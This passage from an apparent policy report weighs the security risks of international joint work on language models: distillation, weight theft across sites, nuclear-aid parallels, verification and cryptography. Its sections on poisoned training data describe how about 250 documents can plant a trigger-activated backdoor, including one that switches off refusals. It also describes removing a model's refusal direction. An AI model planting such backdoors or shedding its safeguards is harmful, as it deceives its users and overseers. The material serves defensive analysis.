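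The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they complain that the Chinese companies broke the American companies' terms of use and made distillation the core of their development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of obtaining data through distillation.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded the next day, urging the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributing China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). She also called for more cooperation, but did not discuss the specific allegations in the reported remarks. Four of the companies did not immediately comment.

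Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled other models for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Most of the listed models did not exist when DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, so the mistake does not refute the accusation. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

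Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations. Both have a commercial interest in the dispute, but they can see their own users' traffic, so it is very plausible that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale. It is much harder to tell from outside how much of those companies' progress depended on distillation.

In a joint programme, distillation weakens the protection of keeping the weights on the owner's server. A partner with enough access could train a partial copy on the model's answers and keep it after the agreement ended. The owner of a secret model would at least know its users by name and could limit how many queries each could make. The agreement could also state whether partners may train on the answers, since they might otherwise do so in good faith.

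The recommended defences could interfere with tests by allied governments. The three agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. Government testers can look much the same as distillers. In the international network's second exercise, Britain ran 13,000 French prompts ten times each, producing 130,000 answers. If a company mistook such a test for distillation and secretly made its answers worse, the testers would draw the wrong conclusions about the model. Testers should therefore register their accounts with the company beforehand.

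### How the risk grows with the number of sites

Suppose that each site holding a copy of the weights has a probability p of a breach in any year, and that breaches at different sites are independent. One site escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n sites escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one breach is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of five sites has an independent 5% risk of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has published a reliable rate for AI laboratories.

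| Sites | One year, 1% risk per site | One year, 5% risk per site | Five years, 5% risk per site each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 23% |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 54% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 72% |
| 9 | 9% | 37% | 90% |

To keep the total yearly risk at 5%, five partners would each have to reduce their own risk to about 1%, a fifth of what would be acceptable for a single site working alone.

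Assuming that breaches are independent can overstate the chance of having at least one. Partners often use the same software and suppliers, so one flaw may let intruders into all five sites at once. In the extreme case, where breaches always happen together, the chance of having any in a given year would be 5%, not 23%. If every site holds the same weights, this lowers the overall risk, because a thief needs only one copy. But if each site holds different secret data, the partners would have fewer years with a breach but could lose all their secrets in one of them.

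The assumption can also make the total look too low, because a breach at one site can lead to others. A stolen password may work on a partner's network, and a partner may accept a clearance without checking it, as the Americans did with Fuchs. Site A's risk then depends on site B's security, and is higher than if A worked alone.

Using the same p for every site also hides differences between them. If four sites each have a 1% risk and one has a 20% risk, the total is 1 − 0.99^4 × 0.8, again about 23%. Almost all of it comes from one site, and bringing that site down to 1% would cut the total to about 5%. A hostile intelligence service will look for the weak site too. The partners should therefore inspect one another and spend money on the worst site first, even if it belongs to another partner. The count of sites should also include subcontractors that hold a copy, since FDO and the Australian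 firm were both subcontractors.

Independent risks matter even more for plans that split a secret among several parties. Forethought's proposal, for example, would require six of the nine founders to act together to unlock the weights. If each founder had an independent 5% risk of a breach each year, the chance that intruders would breach six or more in the same year would be about one in a million. If all nine used the same faulty encryption device, it could be closer to 5%.

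Past cases give a poor estimate of p because victims often notice breaches late or never. The Australian theft went unnoticed for about four months, and Fuchs spied for nearly eight years before investigators identified him.

Not every partner needs a copy of the weights. If four of the five send questions to a server at the fifth, only one site can lose the weights. The other four can still lose passwords or the answers they have received, but the damage would usually be smaller. However, they would depend on the fifth for access, and many governments want their own copy to avoid such dependence.

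### Poisoned training data

A hostile participant may prefer to damage a shared model rather than steal it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperation could let someone place backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure. In a language model, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, so ordinary tests can miss it.

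An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Researchers used to assume that this required controlling a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger.

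The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

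Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the hidden behaviour was more serious. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, and the model's general abilities barely changed. They got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

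The finding has important limits. The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a more complex one, such as sabotaging a particular kind of task, might need more documents. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, and earlier studies disagree about this. In one of the study's experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

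### What partners who pool data can check

If the finding holds for larger models, limiting each partner's share of the data is a weak defence. A partner that supplies 1% of a large dataset still supplies far more than 250 documents. A single employee or an intruder could add poisoned documents even if the partner's government is not hostile. Some may already be in text the partner collected from the public web.

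Reading a sample of the data is a weak check for poisoning. If a partner contributes a million documents and 250 are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has only a 22% chance of seeing a poisoned one (1 − 0.99975^1000). For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 12,000. The reviewer would also have to recognise the poisoned document as suspicious. Software can screen the whole set for odd passages, but it will miss poisoned documents that look ordinary.

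Partners can make tampering easier to trace by recording who supplied each document and by preventing later changes. They can then train small models with and without one partner's data and compare the results. If they find a problem, they know what to remove. Being traceable may deter a government that values the partnership, but not an intruder who expects the partner to be blamed.

Federated learning makes these checks harder because partners can inspect one another's updates for unusual changes, but not the documents used to produce them. Encrypting the updates would help protect each partner's secrets, but it would also hide which party caused a problem, making a saboteur harder to find.

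After training, testers can search for triggers and examine the model's internal activity for signs of hidden behaviour. Nobody can try every phrase, so finding nothing does not prove that the model has no backdoor. Further training on data that one partner has checked itself may weaken a backdoor, but the evidence does not show that it reliably removes one.

A partner that accepts a finished base model has even less to inspect, because the weights do not reveal what text the model was trained on and most suppliers do not publish it. A government can reduce this risk by running a second model from an unrelated supplier on the same important tasks and having a person examine any disagreement. This costs more, and it fails if both models were trained on the same poisoned web pages or if one is a distillation of the other. The check works better for translations and summaries, which a person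 can compare, than for a long program with one hidden flaw.

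## When peaceful help adds to weapons capability

A state can take part in lawful joint research, keep every promise about secrecy, and still gain trained people and tools that its weapons designers can use. Joint work on language models is too new to show how often this happens, but states have traded civilian nuclear technology since the 1950s, and political scientists have studied what the recipients did with it.

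### Civilian nuclear aid and the bomb

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements, signed from 1950 to 2000, to transfer nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. In a statistical comparison, countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

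Such help could make a country more able to build a bomb, because engineers who run a civilian reactor learn to handle radioactive material and plan large nuclear projects. It could also make the country more willing to build one. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann's doctoral dissertation, contains an earlier version of this argument, in which aid builds a nuclear bureaucracy and a knowledge base. A frightened leader then has experts who can promise results and who would gain budgets and prestige from a weapons project.

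Fuhrmann's case studies are India and Pakistan. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor. Pakistan's case is less clear. It had a Canadian-built power reactor and scientists trained abroad, but Khan stole the centrifuge designs it used.

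The size of the effect is easy to misread because weapons programmes are rare. Studies of this kind usually count each country in each year as one observation. Between 1950 and 2000 there were roughly 7,000 of these country-years, and perhaps 15 states began a serious weapons programme, depending on how one counts, which is a rate of about 0.2% a year. If civilian help made a start five times as likely, the rate would still be only about 1%. Seven states built their first nuclear weapon in those decades, so the great majority of the 2,000 agreements did not lead to one. With so few cases, reclassifying two or three countries could change the result noticeably.

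### Which kind of help matters

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in *Correspondence*, an exchange in the same journal that included Fuhrmann. Kroenig had already offered a different explanation in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), which concentrates on "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with designing a bomb, supplies of weapons-grade material, or plants that can produce it. If sensitive help is the real danger, a government can sell power reactors abroad so long as it refuses to sell enrichment plants. But Fuhrmann concludes that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

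A later study, Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), partly supports each of them. It examined technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. It found that since 1972, states receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mining to the handling of spent fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This aid is lawful and openly recorded, like the aid in Fuhrmann's data, but it supports the part of civilian nuclear work closest to making bomb material.

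### Did the aid come first, or the ambition?

A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian nuclear help. Countries that receive it would then build more bombs than other countries even if the help made no difference.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 governments secretly want a bomb, and that half of those 50 will start a programme with or without help. Forty of the 50 ask for civilian aid and get it, as do 460 of the other 950.

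| | Received help | Received no help |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that want a bomb | 40 | 10 |
| Governments that do not | 460 | 490 |
| Weapons programmes started | 20 | 5 |
| Share that start one | 4% | 1% |

A researcher who could not see the governments' intentions would find that aid quadrupled the risk. In this example it did nothing.

Suppliers' choices can also distort the figures. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) used the same agreements to show that states give nuclear help for strategic reasons, such as strengthening their allies. Aid will look more harmful than it is if suppliers favour countries with dangerous neighbours, and safer than it is if they avoid countries they suspect of wanting a bomb.

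None of the studies fully rules out that governments sought help because they already wanted a bomb. Fuhrmann accounts for security threats, one obvious motive for wanting both a reactor and a bomb, but no dataset records leaders' private intentions. Brown and Kaplow study help from an international agency, which reduces the influence of any single supplier's strategy. However, the agency's members request the projects themselves, and a government with secret weapons plans would naturally request help with the fuel cycle. The sensitive assistance Kroenig studies leads most directly to a weapon, so it is also the help that a government seeking a bomb would try hardest to get.

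In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) accepts that energy programmes increase a state's technical capacity but argues that they also restrain it politically. Other governments are more likely to notice a secret weapons project in a country whose nuclear industry they already watch. Sanctions also do more damage, because the country may depend on foreign fuel and parts for its electricity.

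Civilian nuclear help probably made bombs easier to build for governments that wanted them, but the evidence that it made governments want them is much weaker. Miller's argument may be more useful to a state considering joint work on language models, because it suggests what a supplier should keep. A partner that relies on the supplier's server and updates could lose access by misusing them, whereas one with its own copy of the weights has less to lose, and an outsider would have trouble seeing what it did with them.

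### Detecting military use without exposing other secrets

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why states agree to limit some weapons but not others. It rates each technology on how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it, which the paper calls integration.

If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, states need close inspections to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others, so the host will want to keep them out. A technology with both features falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where states need inspections that would reveal too much for them to accept.

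| | Used for a few purposes | Used throughout armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range rockets since 1970: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited or no inspections |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, spacecraft since 1970: no agreements to limit them |

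Technologies can move between these groups. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze their numbers of ballistic missiles. Space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections of both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known centres. American officials could tell them apart from a distance and stopped asking for inspections.

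Peaceful and military uses of satellites became harder to tell apart over time. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, but by the 1980s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. American officials said that they could not verify a ban without inspections, and that inspections would reveal too much about other military and civilian systems.

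Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are as hard to tell apart as those of anything on the list, because the same enrichment plant can supply fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Yet states let IAEA inspectors in. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the isolation of nuclear sites, where an inspector learns little about the host's tanks, aircraft or factories. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would carry out industrial espionage in the nuclear industry, but they raised no wider military concern.

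Vaynman and Volpe's theory fits the history well, though perhaps not as well as their scores suggest. They studied 24 technologies in 29 episodes and counted 23 of the episodes as strong support. They scored the episodes themselves, and one of the strong cases is the motor vehicle, which nobody has agreed to limit. The simplest explanation is that few governments ever wanted to limit it.

### Where language models fall

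Vaynman and Volpe discuss AI only in their conclusion, where they expect it to be widely used and its military and civilian uses to be hard to distinguish. They do not discuss language models separately. An LLM would not strictly qualify for their dataset, which excludes technologies that only support or improve other weapons, but their scales still suit LLMs.

Their first scale has four parts, and LLMs score low on nearly all of them. Physically, a model that plans air strikes and one that plans holidays are both files of numbers. Both go through the same long and expensive stage of training, and they differ only in the fine-tuning at the end. Converting a model from civilian to military use may take only about a day of fine-tuning, as estimated earlier, whereas turning a civilian nuclear programme into a bomb takes months or years. Only deployment gives an observer some clues. A model on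 a secret military network is presumably there for military purposes, but even there it may mostly produce translations and minutes, as the French ministry's GenIAI tool does.

LLMs rate high on integration because the same model can serve a hospital, a bank and an intelligence service, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. An inspector reading a ministry's prompts to check for weapons work would also see the ministry's budget disputes, legal advice and views of its allies.

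The largest models arguably belong in a different category, because a data centre that can train a frontier model is, like a nuclear plant, expensive, rare and visible from the air. States could count these data centres or limit the chips in them. But the building shows only that someone is training a large model, not what the model is for, and fine-tuning for weapons work doesn't require a building like this. Testing what models can do may be a better way to tell them apart, provided that the owner hands over the version it actually uses.

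LLMs therefore belong in the dead zone. For joint research, as opposed to arms control, this means a supplier cannot expect to check how a partner uses a shared model. The supplier should therefore decide what to share as if the partner's armed forces will have it. A clause limiting the work to peaceful purposes would have some political value but would be almost impossible to enforce.

The wide use of LLMs also makes most help less important. Canada gave India something India could not easily have obtained by itself, whereas a partner that receives a general-purpose LLM could often have downloaded one nearly as good. Help adds most to a partner's capability when it provides what the partner cannot download, such as the skill to train large models, specialised military data or the newest weights.

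Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states in this position try to regulate behaviour instead of possession. Partners could agree, for example, never to use a shared model against each other's networks. They would discover a violation only after the damage was done, which Vaynman and Volpe accept in exchange for avoiding inspections.

### Safety research that improves models

Even cooperation limited to safety could add to weapons capability, because a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful for whatever purpose its owner chooses.

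The clearest example is training from human feedback, the technique that turned language models into products. Researchers concerned about safety helped to develop it because they wanted machines to follow human wishes that nobody could write down as exact rules. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and a training program adjusts the LLM so that its answers score higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method made the model better at following instructions, which makes it more useful to military planners as well as to schoolteachers.

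Tests for dangerous capabilities can also be used to train models in them. To find out whether a model can write code that exploits a software flaw, evaluators collect flawed programs and write an automatic grader that checks whether each attack works. A developer can use the same programs and grader for training. The model makes thousands of attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, so the model gets better at writing exploits.

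Other research leaves a model's abilities unchanged but makes them easier to misuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) traced refusals of harmful requests in 13 open-weight models to a single pattern in the models' internal activity. Removing that pattern largely stopped the models from refusing. The finding is useful for building sturdier safeguards, but it also gave everyone with a copy of the weights an easy way to switch off the existing ones.

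These examples do not show that safety research is mostly harmful. Companies would have looked for ways to make models follow instructions anyway, and developers can repair weaknesses that researchers publish. For partners, sharing tools carries more risk than sharing results. Two states can tell each other that a model wrote working exploits for 30 of 100 flaws without exchanging the flaws or the grader. If they do exchange the grader, each should assume that the other can use it to train models.

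### A laboratory trial with novices

These concerns matter less if models cannot teach practical skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs helped beginners do laboratory work that resembles the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The eight-week trial ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, who could each attend up to 39 four-hour sessions.

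Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The virus was a harmless one that biologists use to carry genes into cells.

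The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so, a difference well within chance.

Participants with LLMs made somewhat more progress. In the cell task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the LLM group finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that an LLM made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, so the effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit. The pooled analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers did it after seeing how few people had finished.

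The models were least helpful with assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and beginners could not spot the mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, probably because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a paragraph. People who used the models more did not do better at the cell task. Over the eight weeks, LLM users became less convinced that the models helped, while people without access became more convinced that they would have helped.

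The trial's finding of no significant difference offers limited reassurance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The tasks were also easier than a real project in some respects, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together.

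The models tested are also now out of date. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September 2026, treats that model as having reached the lower of the company's risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known weapons rather than new ones. The trial is best read as a measure of how much mid-2025 chatbots helped untrained people, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

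A partner state would rarely rely on untrained people. It has biologists who can recognise a wrong DNA sequence and ask a better question, so the models might help them more than they helped the students. But experts also have less left to learn, and the trial cannot show which effect is larger.

The students lacked someone to show them what healthy cells look like and how to hold a pipette, which a staff exchange would provide. This suggests that states running a joint biology programme should worry about visiting scientists at least as much as about chatbots. Fuhrmann's finding that even training nuclear scientists raised the risk supports this, although there are doubts about whether the training caused the increase.

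### Attacks on encryption

An attack on an encryption method is mathematics, so code-breaking requires no manual skill. Once someone has written the attack down, other specialists can use it anywhere.

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a software update. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a language model, found the attack with one researcher in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication. Because nobody had deployed HAWK, the discovery was useful and did no harm.

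The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys in bits, which cuts the work needed to break them by far more than half. An attacker needs about 2^128 steps to break a method with 128 bits of strength, but only 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, at 64 bits. A system that performed a trillion steps a second would finish in seven months at 64 bits, compared with some 10^19 years at 128 bits.

Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government about further weaknesses they had found. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances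 in cryptography*, dated 5 December, describes the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and does not announce a pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The case for restriction is strongest when a weakness affects an encryption method already in use. Replacing the method in banks, satellites and weapons can take years, but a published attack works immediately. Even a rumour of a weakness helps other researchers find it.

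The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume discoveries of weaknesses will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stopped looking, others could find the same weaknesses and tell no one, while the people who design replacements fell behind.

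Ideas can be hard to keep secret because other people may discover them independently. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a new kind of encryption that lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept it secret, but three academics in the United States invented the same method independently and published it in 1977. Now that several countries have capable models, a similar secret seems likely to last less than four years. A short delay in publishing to allow time to repair systems is therefore easier to defend than an open-ended pause.

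It is awkward for allies that the NSA heard about the findings first. The agency protects American communications but also reads foreign ones, so it has reasons both to fix a weakness and to keep it secret. Many allied governments use encryption standards that the United States selects. If the NSA controlled the findings, those governments could remain exposed to a weakness that their closest partner knew about. The public statements do not show whether any of them has been told.

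The same conflict would arise inside a joint programme that used LLMs to search for such weaknesses. Each weakness found would need repair but could also be used in an attack, and neither partner could prove that it had not used it. Partners could reduce the temptation by agreeing in advance to report each finding to one another within days and to the designers of the method by a fixed date. A government that wants to keep some findings for its own spies would refuse those terms, and its refusal would at least give the other side useful information before the work began.

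## Research between rival states

Allies can often rely on trust when they cannot enforce a clause in an agreement, but rivals have to assume that the other side's armed forces will use whatever it learns. The United States and the Soviet Union still did some very sensitive research together during the Cold War, though none of it involved AI. The United States and China have held official talks on AI since 2024, but these have not led to any publicly known joint research on language models.

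### Measuring each other's bombs

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. By 1988 neither country had ratified it, because they disagreed about how to measure a test's yield.

Seismologists could estimate the yield from recordings made thousands of kilometres away. The magnitude m of the tremor rises with the yield Y in kilotons:

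m = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

The value of a depends on the local rock. Tremors travel better from Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, than from Nevada, and a common estimate puts a about 0.35 higher for Semipalatinsk. Using the Nevada value for Soviet tests would overestimate their yields by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or 2.9, so a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 290. American officials corrected for the difference but argued about its size, and they could not settle the argument without knowing the true yield of some Soviet tests.

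The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into the ground a few metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and electrical pulses sent along the cable show how fast the intact part shortens. A larger bomb produces a faster shock wave, so engineers can work out the yield from the speed. Soviet officials preferred distant recordings, which kept American equipment away from their bombs.

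American and Soviet weapons scientists joined the diplomats in Geneva in 1987, and the two sides decided to try the methods on two real explosions, one in each country (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Joint Verification Experiment*). Experts toured each other's test sites in January 1988. The US Air Force then flew steel tubing and 59 tonnes of CORRTEX equipment to Semipalatinsk (captions in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *JVE at Nevada Test Site*). The United States had 34 technicians there that summer, and six of the Soviet scientists in Nevada were at the site for three earlier American tests (Los Angeles Times, *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*).

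The Americans fired their bomb in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviets fired theirs at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each side was to try both methods at both sites and share the data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

Each host had to reveal the layout of its test site, the depth of the bomb, the type of rock and the yield. Each government also told the other the yields of five of its past tests. They did not have to reveal how their bombs worked. A cable so close to a bomb could pick up electrical signals that give away details of its design, so the two sides later agreed on rules that provided for equipment to block such signals.

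After the second test, the White House said that CORRTEX had proved effective and non-intrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). But the experiment also helped the Soviet case, because it gave seismologists a Soviet explosion of known size and so a better value for *a*. With a well-calibrated site, they could estimate a yield to within a factor of about 1.3, so they would estimate a 150-kiloton test at between 115 and 195 kilotons. That was close to the accuracy American officials expected from CORRTEX.

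In June 1990 the two presidents signed new rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty took effect that December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet test under the treaty. The personal contacts proved more useful. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, begins its history of cooperation between American and Russian weapons laboratories with the experiment. After the Soviet Union collapsed, scientists from those laboratories worked together to protect Russian nuclear material from theft.

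### Locks and space stations

A state can also help a rival without a joint project. In the early 1960s the United States developed Permissive Action Links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a code. It shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans as well. Bucknall and colleagues add that early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. Later locks are built deep into the weapon, so explaining one would reveal more about the weapon.

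Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could similarly share a technique that reliably stops an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval. However, some safety techniques also make a language model more useful, as training from human feedback did, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

Russia and the United States have depended on each other for decades to run the International Space Station. Russia joined the project in 1993, partly because Washington wanted Russian rocket engineers to have work that did not involve selling missiles. The Russian section does most of the work of keeping the station in orbit, and the American section supplies most of the electricity. The partners kept running the station together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 because neither could easily run it alone. Partners that each held a copy of a language model's weights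 would not depend on each other in this way.

Congress, by contrast, has barred NASA since 2011 from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese companies. The ban is a clause in NASA's budget law, known as the Wolf Amendment after the congressman who wrote it. NASA can obtain an exception if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology. In 2013 NASA officials turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference on distant planets, then admitted that they had misread the law and reversed the decision.

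China built its own space station, Tiangong, and finished the basic structure in 2022. The restriction evidently did not stop the Chinese space programme, though it may have denied it some American know-how. Because of the restriction, NASA also learns less about Chinese work than it would as a partner. The comparison with Russia is imperfect because Russia could offer decades of experience with space stations in 1993, while China had no comparable record in 2011.

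### Four risks and four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues ask which AI safety research is least dangerous to share with a rival. They name four risks. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways. It could help the rival more than the state sharing it. It could expose secrets about AI or about something else, such as a power grid. It could also give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by planting a backdoor.

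They apply these risks to four areas: methods for verifying claims about AI systems, shared protocols, infrastructure for research, and evaluations.

| Area | More capability everywhere | More help for the rival | Exposed secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if the method only confirms a known claim | Possible if it reveals new facts about a model | Chip designs, data-centre security | A hidden flaw that lets a state fake compliance |
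| Protocols | Very little | Very little if both sides already know the content | Little, outside national security topics | Rules written to favour one side's companies |
| Infrastructure | Research software and computers also help to build stronger models | Possible, but partners may notice | National systems that the shared one builds on | Misuse of computers, planted backdoors |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, as developers chase high scores | Prompting techniques, tests that guide training | Much in cyber security, little in tests for bias | Access to models and test systems |

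Verification is relatively well suited to joint research between rival states because it starts from a claim that someone has already made. An evaluator might try to find out what data a model was trained on, while a verifier is given a model and a dataset and only has to confirm or refute that the model was trained on that dataset. Similarly, a method for confirming how much computing power a training run used would not teach anyone how to train a better model.

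The partners can also limit what a verification tool detects. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed foreign aircraft to photograph their territory. Each aircraft carried certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the host could inspect the aircraft before take-off or supply one of its own. An AI inspection could likewise reveal the number of chips in a building without revealing their serial numbers or the network's layout.

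Protocols are written procedures, such as those for reporting an accident or deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They mostly record what both sides already know, so the partners need not share models or secrets. The partners might agree on general ways to protect model weights, for instance, while each keeps its own security measures private. The main danger is political, because states and companies have often tried to shape international standards to suit their own products, though Bucknall and colleagues consider serious abuse the exception.

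Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. A shared computing cluster could run safety experiments, but it could also train a model for cyber attacks. Shared software for running public tests is much safer, and Britain and Singapore have already published software of this kind.

Methods for finding a model's limits are often sensitive because they can also be used to improve the model. For example, testers discovered that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and developers then built the instruction into their products. Joint tests may also require access to an unreleased model. Rivals could avoid most of these risks by testing only for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased statements, or by studying what makes a test reliable.

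### How far to trust the ranking

The best reason to doubt that verification belongs near the top is that a rival could hide a flaw in a jointly built verification tool. A backdoor in a shared benchmark would make some scores wrong, but one in a tool that checks compliance with a treaty would let the rival break the treaty while appearing to comply. The other side would then be worse off than with no tool, because it would have stopped worrying about violations.

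Bucknall and colleagues recognise the danger and propose to develop such tools in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws. This helps, but it does not guarantee that reviewers will find every flaw. In 2024 an engineer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression program. A contributor had planted it after spending more than two years winning the maintainer's trust, and the engineer noticed only because logins took half a second longer than usual. Reviewers are even less likely to find a backdoor in a chip, since they cannot simply read its circuits as they read code.

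The 1988 experiment offers a better solution. American and Soviet scientists agreed on the methods together, but each side brought its own equipment, so neither had to trust a device the other had built. Two AI powers could similarly publish the design of a tool and then build separate versions. Using two tools would lead to more disputes, however. If each tool wrongly reported a violation in 2% of inspections and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 inspections would be 64% with one tool and 87% with two.

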